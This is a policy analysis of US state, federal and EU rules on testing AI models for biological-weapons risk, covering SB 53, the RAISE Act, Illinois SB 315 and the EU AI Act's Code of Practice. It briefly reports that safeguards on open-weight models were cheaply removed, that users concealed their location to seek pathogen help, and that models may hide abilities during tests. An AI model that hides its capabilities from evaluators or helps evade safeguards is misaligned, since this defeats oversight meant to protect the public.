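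The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federally funded institutions use gene synthesis suppliers with robust screening, and that the government enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' word. Extending the duty to everyone probably requires Congress. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group ARI asked for clearer authority to regulate synthesis, possibly under the statutes behind the select agent list. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for a legal requirement in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

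Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen both their orders and their customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, suppliers would also undergo audits and help detect orders split among several companies. The summary puts the maximum civil penalties at $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation.

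The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* would place no duty on AI developers. Anyone receiving federal funds could buy only from suppliers that complied, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. The bill would also have the government assess gaps in its wider oversight of biological risk. Screening is described in the bill's findings as a "stopgap" while the government works out something more comprehensive. The last action BillTrack50 lists is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

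### Could screening replace model testing?

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a bioengineering researcher, argues that AI tools can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but that nobody can manufacture a virus without vital parts of the biology supply chain. If building a pathogen requires buying such materials, testing the models that help design one may seem unnecessary.

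Screening has an advantage here because it works the same way whichever model produced the design. It could catch an order designed with a foreign model, a model whose developer was unaware of the rules, or an open-weight model without its safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes tests in which her team found several open-weight models quite comparable in capability to frontier models and could remove their safeguards easily and cheaply.

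But the argument depends on universal, reliable DNA screening, which does not currently exist. American suppliers can legally choose not to screen orders, and a laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without ordering it. Screening can also miss a dangerous sequence that does not resemble anything on the list used to check orders. In 2017, Canadian researchers rebuilt an infectious horsepox virus using DNA from a commercial supplier that checked orders against lists of regulated pathogens.

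S. 3741 could close some of these gaps, but it would not stop every kind of attacker. RAND's August 2026 report, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, examines how different people might carry out an attack at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, and where safeguards could interrupt them. Someone working alone with little money may fail for lack of materials. A state or a well-funded group can bypass suppliers, so RAND's strategy relies more on persuading them that they would be caught or that the attack would achieve little.

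The report therefore recommends nine measures that work together. Only one concerns screening customers and products. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks, and two detect misuse by monitoring how people use models and sharing the warning signs. Monitoring can reveal misuse before anyone orders DNA. For example, Anthropic has disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks.

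Screening and model testing also depend on each other, since a model might help someone get past the screening. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that fixed lists will not be enough once novel organisms become fairly easy to design. It judged that ability to be well beyond the most advanced AI of its time, but possibly closer than it seemed. Developers and outside testers can check models for it directly, while a DNA supplier sees only its orders and cannot tell when models have acquired it.

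However, RAND's report does not quite argue for a legal duty to test. Its published summary lists safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive systems, but not testing before release. The case for testing depends on the further claim that developers need to measure what a model can do before they can sensibly decide whether to restrict it. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, from a commission of former senior policymakers, calls for investment in model evaluation and in DNA screening that adapts to new threats.

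There is still a reasonable case for requiring screening first. Guerra told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", and a screening law would apply to orders designed with models that are already public. But RAND warns that some safeguards will take years to build and that several will work poorly if the United States acts alone. Waiting is riskiest with open-weight models. The developer of Model C can keep the weights private if it finds a dangerous capability before release, but it cannot recover them once people have downloaded them.

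## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

None of the three states requires a developer to run a biological evaluation. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, to follow that policy, and to summarise any assessments they made under it when they release a model. New York will impose nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. From 2028, Illinois will require such a policy and a yearly audit by an outside auditor. The auditor must check whether the developer obeyed the law but need not test a model.

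### Which developers SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

California's SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the main training run, as some have argued it should.

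Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Nearly all the provisions relevant to biology apply only to large frontier developers. Other frontier developers must publish a short notice with each new model, including facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

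Because the law counts revenue rather than investment, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has few customers could train a model above the compute threshold and release it without publishing anything about biological risk.

The compute threshold also keeps the number of covered models small. The research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026 and about fifteen lay between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026. These are outsiders' estimates, and a developer's own records could show that its model is on the other side of the threshold.

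### The words on biological weapons

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

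An epidemic would easily pass the casualty threshold, but it is less clear whether the model's help would qualify. Help that made a novice competent might not be "expert-level", even if the attack would have failed without it.

The definition also excludes information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Tailored advice on a failing experiment probably differs in form from the textbooks and papers behind it, because they aren't written for one person's problem. A developer could still argue that all the virology information its chatbot provides is already in textbooks and journals. An uplift study would help settle the question for a given model.

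Another exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. The definition would therefore still include harm by an attacker who used a language model to operate a biological design tool, if the model materially contributed.

### What a large developer must publish

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. Several of them bear directly on biological evaluation:

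- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them
- how it applies safeguards in response to those assessments
- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use

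The remaining items include protecting unreleased weights from theft, responding to incidents and taking account of national and international standards. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Offering weights for download counts as deployment, so the duty also covers open-weight models. But the developer may publish the report on the day of release, which gives outside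 biologists no time to object beforehand.

The law also covers developers' internal use of their own models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, as was the case with the reports that Biden's 2023 order demanded.

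Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. They have stronger grounds for redacting details about biology than about most subjects, because those details could help an attacker. A reader may therefore learn that a developer ran biological tests and was satisfied with the results, but not learn enough to judge whether the tests were hard.

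### Does SB 53 compel a biological evaluation?

There is a reasonable argument that the statute requires testing for biological risk. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the statute lists help with biological weapons as a source of that risk, so a framework that ignored biology would arguably not comply. The developer must also follow its framework, and it is hard to see how a company could assess a model's biological capabilities year after year without ever testing them.

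However, SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter, but sets no minimum for the approach, and an assessment does not have to be a test. Suppose the developer of Model A is deciding whether its framework should commit it to a controlled trial with novices in a laboratory, a benchmark of virology questions, or a memo by staff scientists on whether the new model is likely to differ much from its predecessor. SB 53 does not rank these methods. The developer would break the law if it published a framework promising the trial and then skipped it, but it would probably comply if it published one promising the memo and wrote the memo, even without asking the model any questions about biology.

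SB 53 therefore belongs at the first level of duty, publishing a policy on testing, but the state can also enforce the policy. For a developer whose framework promises biological tests, the effect is close to the second level, testing by one's own method. The largest developers had made such promises before the law existed and can still drop the tests openly, so SB 53 mainly makes it harder for them to do so quietly. A developer could weaken its policy, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later, because the law allows 30 days to publish a changed framework, but it would have to summarise its assessments on the day of release.

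Under SB 53, a developer's duties to assess and reduce risks depend on what it has put in its own framework. CSIS lists assessing risks, reducing them, and writing and publishing a safety protocol among the obligations common to all nine frameworks it compares. That list fairly describes what legislators expect developers to do, but it overstates what SB 53 requires.

A developer's own framework also determines what it must do after a bad result. The developer must withhold a model that crosses a certain threshold only if its framework commits it to doing so. Otherwise, it may publish the alarming result and release the model.

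### Transparency or a duty to reduce risk

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticises SB 53 for not requiring developers to reduce the risks they find. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, and would have barred release if the risk was unreasonable. According to CSIS, it would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

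SB 1047 covered only models above 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million to train, plus expensive modified versions. Newsom's main reason for vetoing it was that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". Model B, the DNA model, is one of these smaller, specialised models. The law Newsom signed a year later has the same compute threshold, so it doesn't cover Model B either.

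According to the findings at the start of SB 53, the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The legislature argued that compulsory reporting would let officials and the public see what the companies were doing and reward good practice, without burdening smaller firms behind the frontier. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism. This supports the legislature's claim that voluntary reporting was uneven.

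Another reason to begin with disclosure is that scientists still disagree about which biological tests are informative. If a legislature had written a test into law in 2025, that test might now be so easy that it no longer distinguishes one frontier model from another. A later legislature could use published frameworks and results to write a better standard.

ARI is nonetheless right about the text, and the legislature nearly conceded the point. It wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections do not require them to take it. Transparency reduces risk only if someone can understand what a developer publishes and has the means to press the developer to change course. Redactions make that harder for biological risks than for most others.

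### How New York weakened the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a considerably stronger bill in June 2025. The version it passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a large developer to have a written protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm through a biological weapon. The developer also had to record its tests and results, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. It had to put appropriate safeguards in place and could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

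That text came close to the second level of duty. Developers could have chosen their own tests, but a protocol with no testing procedure would not have complied. The text also barred unsafe deployment, a consequence that SB 53 lacks. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation or to impose penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley. The amendment repeals the original article and replaces it with a text modelled closely on California's. It removes the bar, the duty to keep repeatable test records and the separate duty to implement safeguards. It also lowers the maximum penalties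 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, and it requires the same report at release. It differs from SB 53 mostly in degree. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter in its framework, which makes it a little easier for the state to reject a vague document. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

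New York requires large frontier developers to register, but it does not require approval of a model before release. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not test results, and the office has no power to refuse a model because it is dangerous.

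The new office could make the law more demanding, since it may write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. It might ask developers for more information about their biological tests. But the act does not clearly empower it to order a test that a developer has not chosen to run, so the RAISE Act, like SB 53, stays at the first level.

### The Illinois audit

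Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require independent audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The act repeats most of California's text. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework on the same ten matters and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

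Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

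This audit could matter for biological testing. If a framework promises expert red-teaming before each release, the auditor must determine whether it took place and can ask to see the results. At present, the public mostly has to rely on the developer's own account.

But the auditor judges compliance with the law's section on frameworks, which lets the developer choose the tests. If a company promises an easy virology quiz and runs it, the auditor can report that it did what it promised. The act does not require the auditor to test the model, employ a biologist or give an opinion on whether the model is safe. The audit is also annual, so a model could be on sale for months before the auditor looks at how the developer assessed it. The audit therefore falls short of the fourth level, testing by an outsider. The Illinois act belongs at the first level, though with a better check on whether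 developers do what they promised.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Covered models | General models above 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Specified biological test | None | None | None |
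| Outside check | Developer reports whether it used one | Developer reports whether it used one | Annual audit of compliance |
| Bar on releasing a dangerous model | None | None; removed by amendment | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawmakers elsewhere have struggled to keep outside testing in their bills. CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, which met fierce opposition. California's senators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but the final text two months later did not include it. Illinois kept its requirement, but as an audit of compliance.

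### California's voluntary assessors

Another California bill, SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' legislative tracker (*SB 813*, 2026). It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which are private bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Working groups are to help identify standards.

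The law does not require developers to use these bodies. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, said in a California Senate press release that it establishes independent, third-party evaluations of AI, but the release also describes the scheme as a "voluntary flexible framework". The scheme may eventually make it easier for a developer that wants an outside biological evaluation to choose a credible assessor.

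Under an early draft, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified models, following plans that had to address biological threats among other dangers. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given developers a reason to take part and have their models tested, but a lenient certifier might also have shielded a careless company from liability. The summary of the enacted version contains no such presumption.

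A later draft of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405, a companion bill on enrolling AI auditors with the state, also passed. The final version dropped that condition. Enrolment rules determine who may offer audits but don't require AI developers to buy one. The two California measures could still help Illinois, where large developers will need qualified auditors from 2028.

### Penalties and enforcement

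Of the three laws, only California's SB 53 was in force during 2026. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, on the grounds that a developer failed to publish or send a required document, made a misleading statement, failed to report an incident or failed to follow its own framework. In Illinois, too, only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

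The fines are small for companies of this size. The developer of Model A has annual revenue of $2 billion, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.05% of that. Delaying a major release by a week to finish a biological study could easily cost more. The threat of a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise probably matters more to these companies than the fine.

Violations are also hard to detect, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company ran the tests its framework describes. SB 53 relies partly on employees, protecting staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York removed similar protections from the RAISE Act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.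 From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on the disclosures received from such employees, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish one on safety incidents. These reports will give the public its first official view of how the law is working, but neither has to assess the quality of developers' biological tests.

### Models A, B and C under the state laws

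Model A's developer is a large frontier developer in all three states. To release the model in California today, it needs a published framework that covers biological weapons and a report summarising any assessments it made under that framework. It must also run any biological tests it committed to in the framework. New York will require its own filing starting in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits a year later.

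Model B falls outside the laws at every step. It used a hundredth of the compute needed for coverage, and it is probably not a foundation model, because its developer trained it on DNA rather than broad data and built it for a narrow range of tasks. Even with a thousand times the training compute, it might still not be covered. Biden's 2023 order had a separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, but none of the three states copied it.

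Model C was trained with half the threshold amount of compute, and its developer has one-fifth of the threshold revenue. The developer can publish the weights in all three states without writing a framework or a report. If it continued training the model past a total of 10^26 operations, it would become a frontier developer, but with $100 million in revenue it would only have to provide the short notice, report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk.

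California's legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, recognizing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only to keep them focused on frontier models and well-resourced developers. These updates are more likely to raise the compute threshold than to extend the law to small DNA models.

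### Executive Order 14365

The federal government might block these laws. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. According to CSIS, the order creates an AI litigation task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlines possible limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

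The order does not itself preempt any state law, because preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation based on one, so the task force would have to win in court. It could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce, since a developer normally releases one model for the whole country, or that requiring safety reports violates the companies' freedom of speech. California could answer that its law lets developers design their models and choose their tests, and that states have long regulated dangers to their residents.

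SB 53's drafters prepared for such a challenge. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and if a court strikes down one provision, the rest can remain in effect. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. That exception could matter if a federal testing agreement were a contract and required a developer to keep biological results secret.

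The order has not deterred state legislatures. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month Trump signed the order, Illinois followed in July 2026, and California added SB 813 in September. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. New York weakened its law after the order, but CSIS links the retreat on outside evaluation to industry opposition, and Hochul had already negotiated changes when she signed the act.

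The threat to federal funding may worry a state more than a lawsuit, because a governor has to weigh that money against a law that affects a handful of companies. The order doesn't immediately change what developers must do. SB 53 binds them until a court blocks it, California repeals it or Congress preempts it. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that the administration considers cumbersome.

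## Does the EU AI Act require it?

The AI Act comes very close to requiring it for the largest general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their "systemic risks". A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who fail to do so. But the articles that impose these duties do not mention biology. Biological weapons appear in the Act's preamble and, in much more detail, in a code of practice that no company has to sign.

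### Which models the duty covers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies directly, without national legislation. It applies to any "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market, whether or not they charge for it. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there.

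The duty to evaluate applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. It is therefore unclear whether a DNA model such as Model B qualifies.

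The model must also pose systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model does so if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

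The Commission can also designate a smaller general-purpose model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a designated model's provider takes on the same duties as the others. An annex lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, and the types of input and output the model handles, such as biological sequences. A general-purpose model that was unusually good with DNA could therefore be a candidate for designation below the compute threshold.

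The Commission can change the threshold and is reviewing it. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote, in a statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They thought the threshold might have been appropriate when only a handful of models exceeded it. If the Commission raised the threshold to keep the number of providers small, Model C could fall below it.

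### What Article 55 demands

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.

The EU AI Act goes further than the American state laws, under which a developer's obligations depend largely on what it has committed to in its own policy. The Act requires a provider to evaluate its model even if the provider's policy includes no such commitment.

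Article 55 doesn't specify when the evaluation must take place, and no other article sets a deadline, but the preamble states that providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The Act also requires technical documentation that includes evaluation results, and the Commission's AI Office can demand to see it. A provider that released a model before testing it would therefore have trouble defending itself.

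### Where biological risk enters

The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety and public security that can spread at scale. An epidemic started with a model's help would fit, but so would many other harms, and the definition does not specify which of them a provider must test for.

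Recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs in the Act's preamble that explain its purpose, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and mentions that a model could lower the barriers to developing weapons. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a preamble has no binding force of its own.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the detail for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

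An appendix to the safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious people or significantly increase the harm they could do, so it includes help for novices as well as experts.

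### What signatories of the Code must do

A signatory first writes a safety framework, which it must finalise at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. In the framework, the company defines tiers of risk by what a model can do, explains which risks it will accept and why, and names the points during development at which it will run quicker tests. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

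Before release, the company has to complete a full risk assessment. For biology, it would write scenarios of how an attacker might use the model, collect evidence from research and past incidents, evaluate the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. If the risk is too high by its own criteria, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again.

The Code does not prescribe a biological test, but its examples of suitable methods include question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming and studies of human uplift. It also allows substitutes for evaluations that would need classified material, so biological testers can use their usual harmless stand-ins. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. A benchmark might therefore be enough for a weak model, but the maker of a leading model would struggle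 to justify relying on one alone.

The Code also requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and reproducible. The teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the subject, so a biological evaluation needs biologists. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, so giving testers only a weekend before launch would be hard to justify.

Testers must also try hard to bring out what a model can do. They must guard against a model hiding its abilities during a test and match the resources of likely attackers, which can mean giving the model more computing time, tools or extra training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared this rule with what developers had published and found, for instance, CBRN results that counted a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. This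 is sensible because an attacker can ask more than once.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, as well as testing it themselves. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, describes two exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the Code's process, or if the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator.

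The comparison with an earlier model depends on relevant benchmarks and on there being no differences that would make the new model more dangerous. It saves effort when a company releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. But whether an outsider examines the model at all could then depend on a benchmark score.

The exception for companies that search for a tester and fail to find one could matter more in biology than elsewhere, because few organisations have both the biologists and the secure facilities to test a leading model for weapons risk. A company that finds no tester can still release its model, but it must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

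### The report to the AI Office

The signatory then writes a Model Report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, and the results of its evaluations. The report also includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can check whether the company has interpreted its results fairly. The AI Office should learn much more from this report than the public learns from a typical system card.

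The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report. The regulator may therefore receive an on-time report only on the day of release, and with an extension, the full biological results could arrive three weeks after customers start using the model.

The Code lets a signatory go ahead with a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's amended RAISE Act restricts release in this way. But under the Code, the company itself sets and applies the criteria for acceptable risk, and it does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

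CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The chapter matters most to companies that had tested little before. For a company that already ran extensive biological evaluations, the main changes are that the regulator can see the results and that outside testing is expected. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework that companies can copy, with sections on evaluation teams, resources and similarly safe models.

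### Signatories and non-signatories

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The first list of signatories, published that August, included no Chinese developers.

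A company that has not signed the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55. The article's second paragraph (reproduced in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*) requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

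The Code therefore affects companies that rejected it. If Meta released a systemic-risk model in Europe without any biological evaluation, officials would ask why it had left out a risk that its competitors assess. Meta could point to a different method of assessing the risk, or to evidence that the model didn't pose it, but would find it much harder to argue that biology was irrelevant.

Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to prove compliance and can count in its favour when the Commission sets a fine, but it does not make the Code law. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, so to fine one for breaking a promise under the Code, it would have to show that the company had also breached Article 55.

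### Is this a biological testing mandate?

The argument that the Act requires biological testing starts with Article 55, under which a provider "shall" evaluate its model and "shall" assess possible systemic risks. The preamble lists biological weapons among those risks, and leading developers already test for them, so an evaluation that ignored biology would hardly reflect the state of the art. The Commission appears to agree. When enforcement began, it said that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including CBRN incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

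Someone who disagrees can point out that the binding articles never name biology, that a recital cannot create a duty, and that companies may decline to sign the Code. "Address" is also broader than "test", so a provider might assess biological risk by showing that its model performs worse than others already on the market, without running any new laboratory exercise. Article 55 refers to standardised protocols, but neither the Act nor the Code contains one for biology.

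The first reading is stronger on whether a provider must consider biological risk, since no provider of a leading model could plausibly comply with Article 55 while ignoring it. The second is stronger on how a provider must test, because the law leaves so much choice of method that two providers could run tests of very different difficulty and both claim to have complied. No court has yet ruled on the question.

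| | The Act, for every provider of a systemic-risk model | The Code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Yes | Yes, normally with state-of-the-art methods |
| Cover biological risk | Yes, on the better reading | Yes, by name |
| Finish before release | Stated in the preamble only | Yes |
| Use outside evaluators | Not stated in Article 55 | Yes, with two exceptions |
| Give results to the AI Office | When it asks | By release, or up to 15 business days later |
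| Hold back a model that is too risky | Must mitigate the risk, by means not specified | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
| Obtain approval | No | No |

The Act therefore creates a duty at the second level, which is testing by the developer's own method. Its mention of standardised protocols points towards a set standard, but that standard has yet to be written. A signatory also accepts part of the fourth level, which is testing by an outsider, although it chooses the outsider and can sometimes skip this testing.

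### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers faced no penalty for breaching the duty in its first year. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office now supervises general-purpose models directly. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change this. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the postponement in those amendments applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, which a different chapter of the Act covers.

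The AI Office can ask a provider for documents and test results. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that breaches its duties under the Act or obstructs an evaluation faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

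The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation would work. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the work. These powers should let biologists test a model without its safeguards. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider does not see the questions. This protects the integrity of the test and keeps the questions confidential, which matters in biology because a good set of questions about pathogens is itself sensitive.

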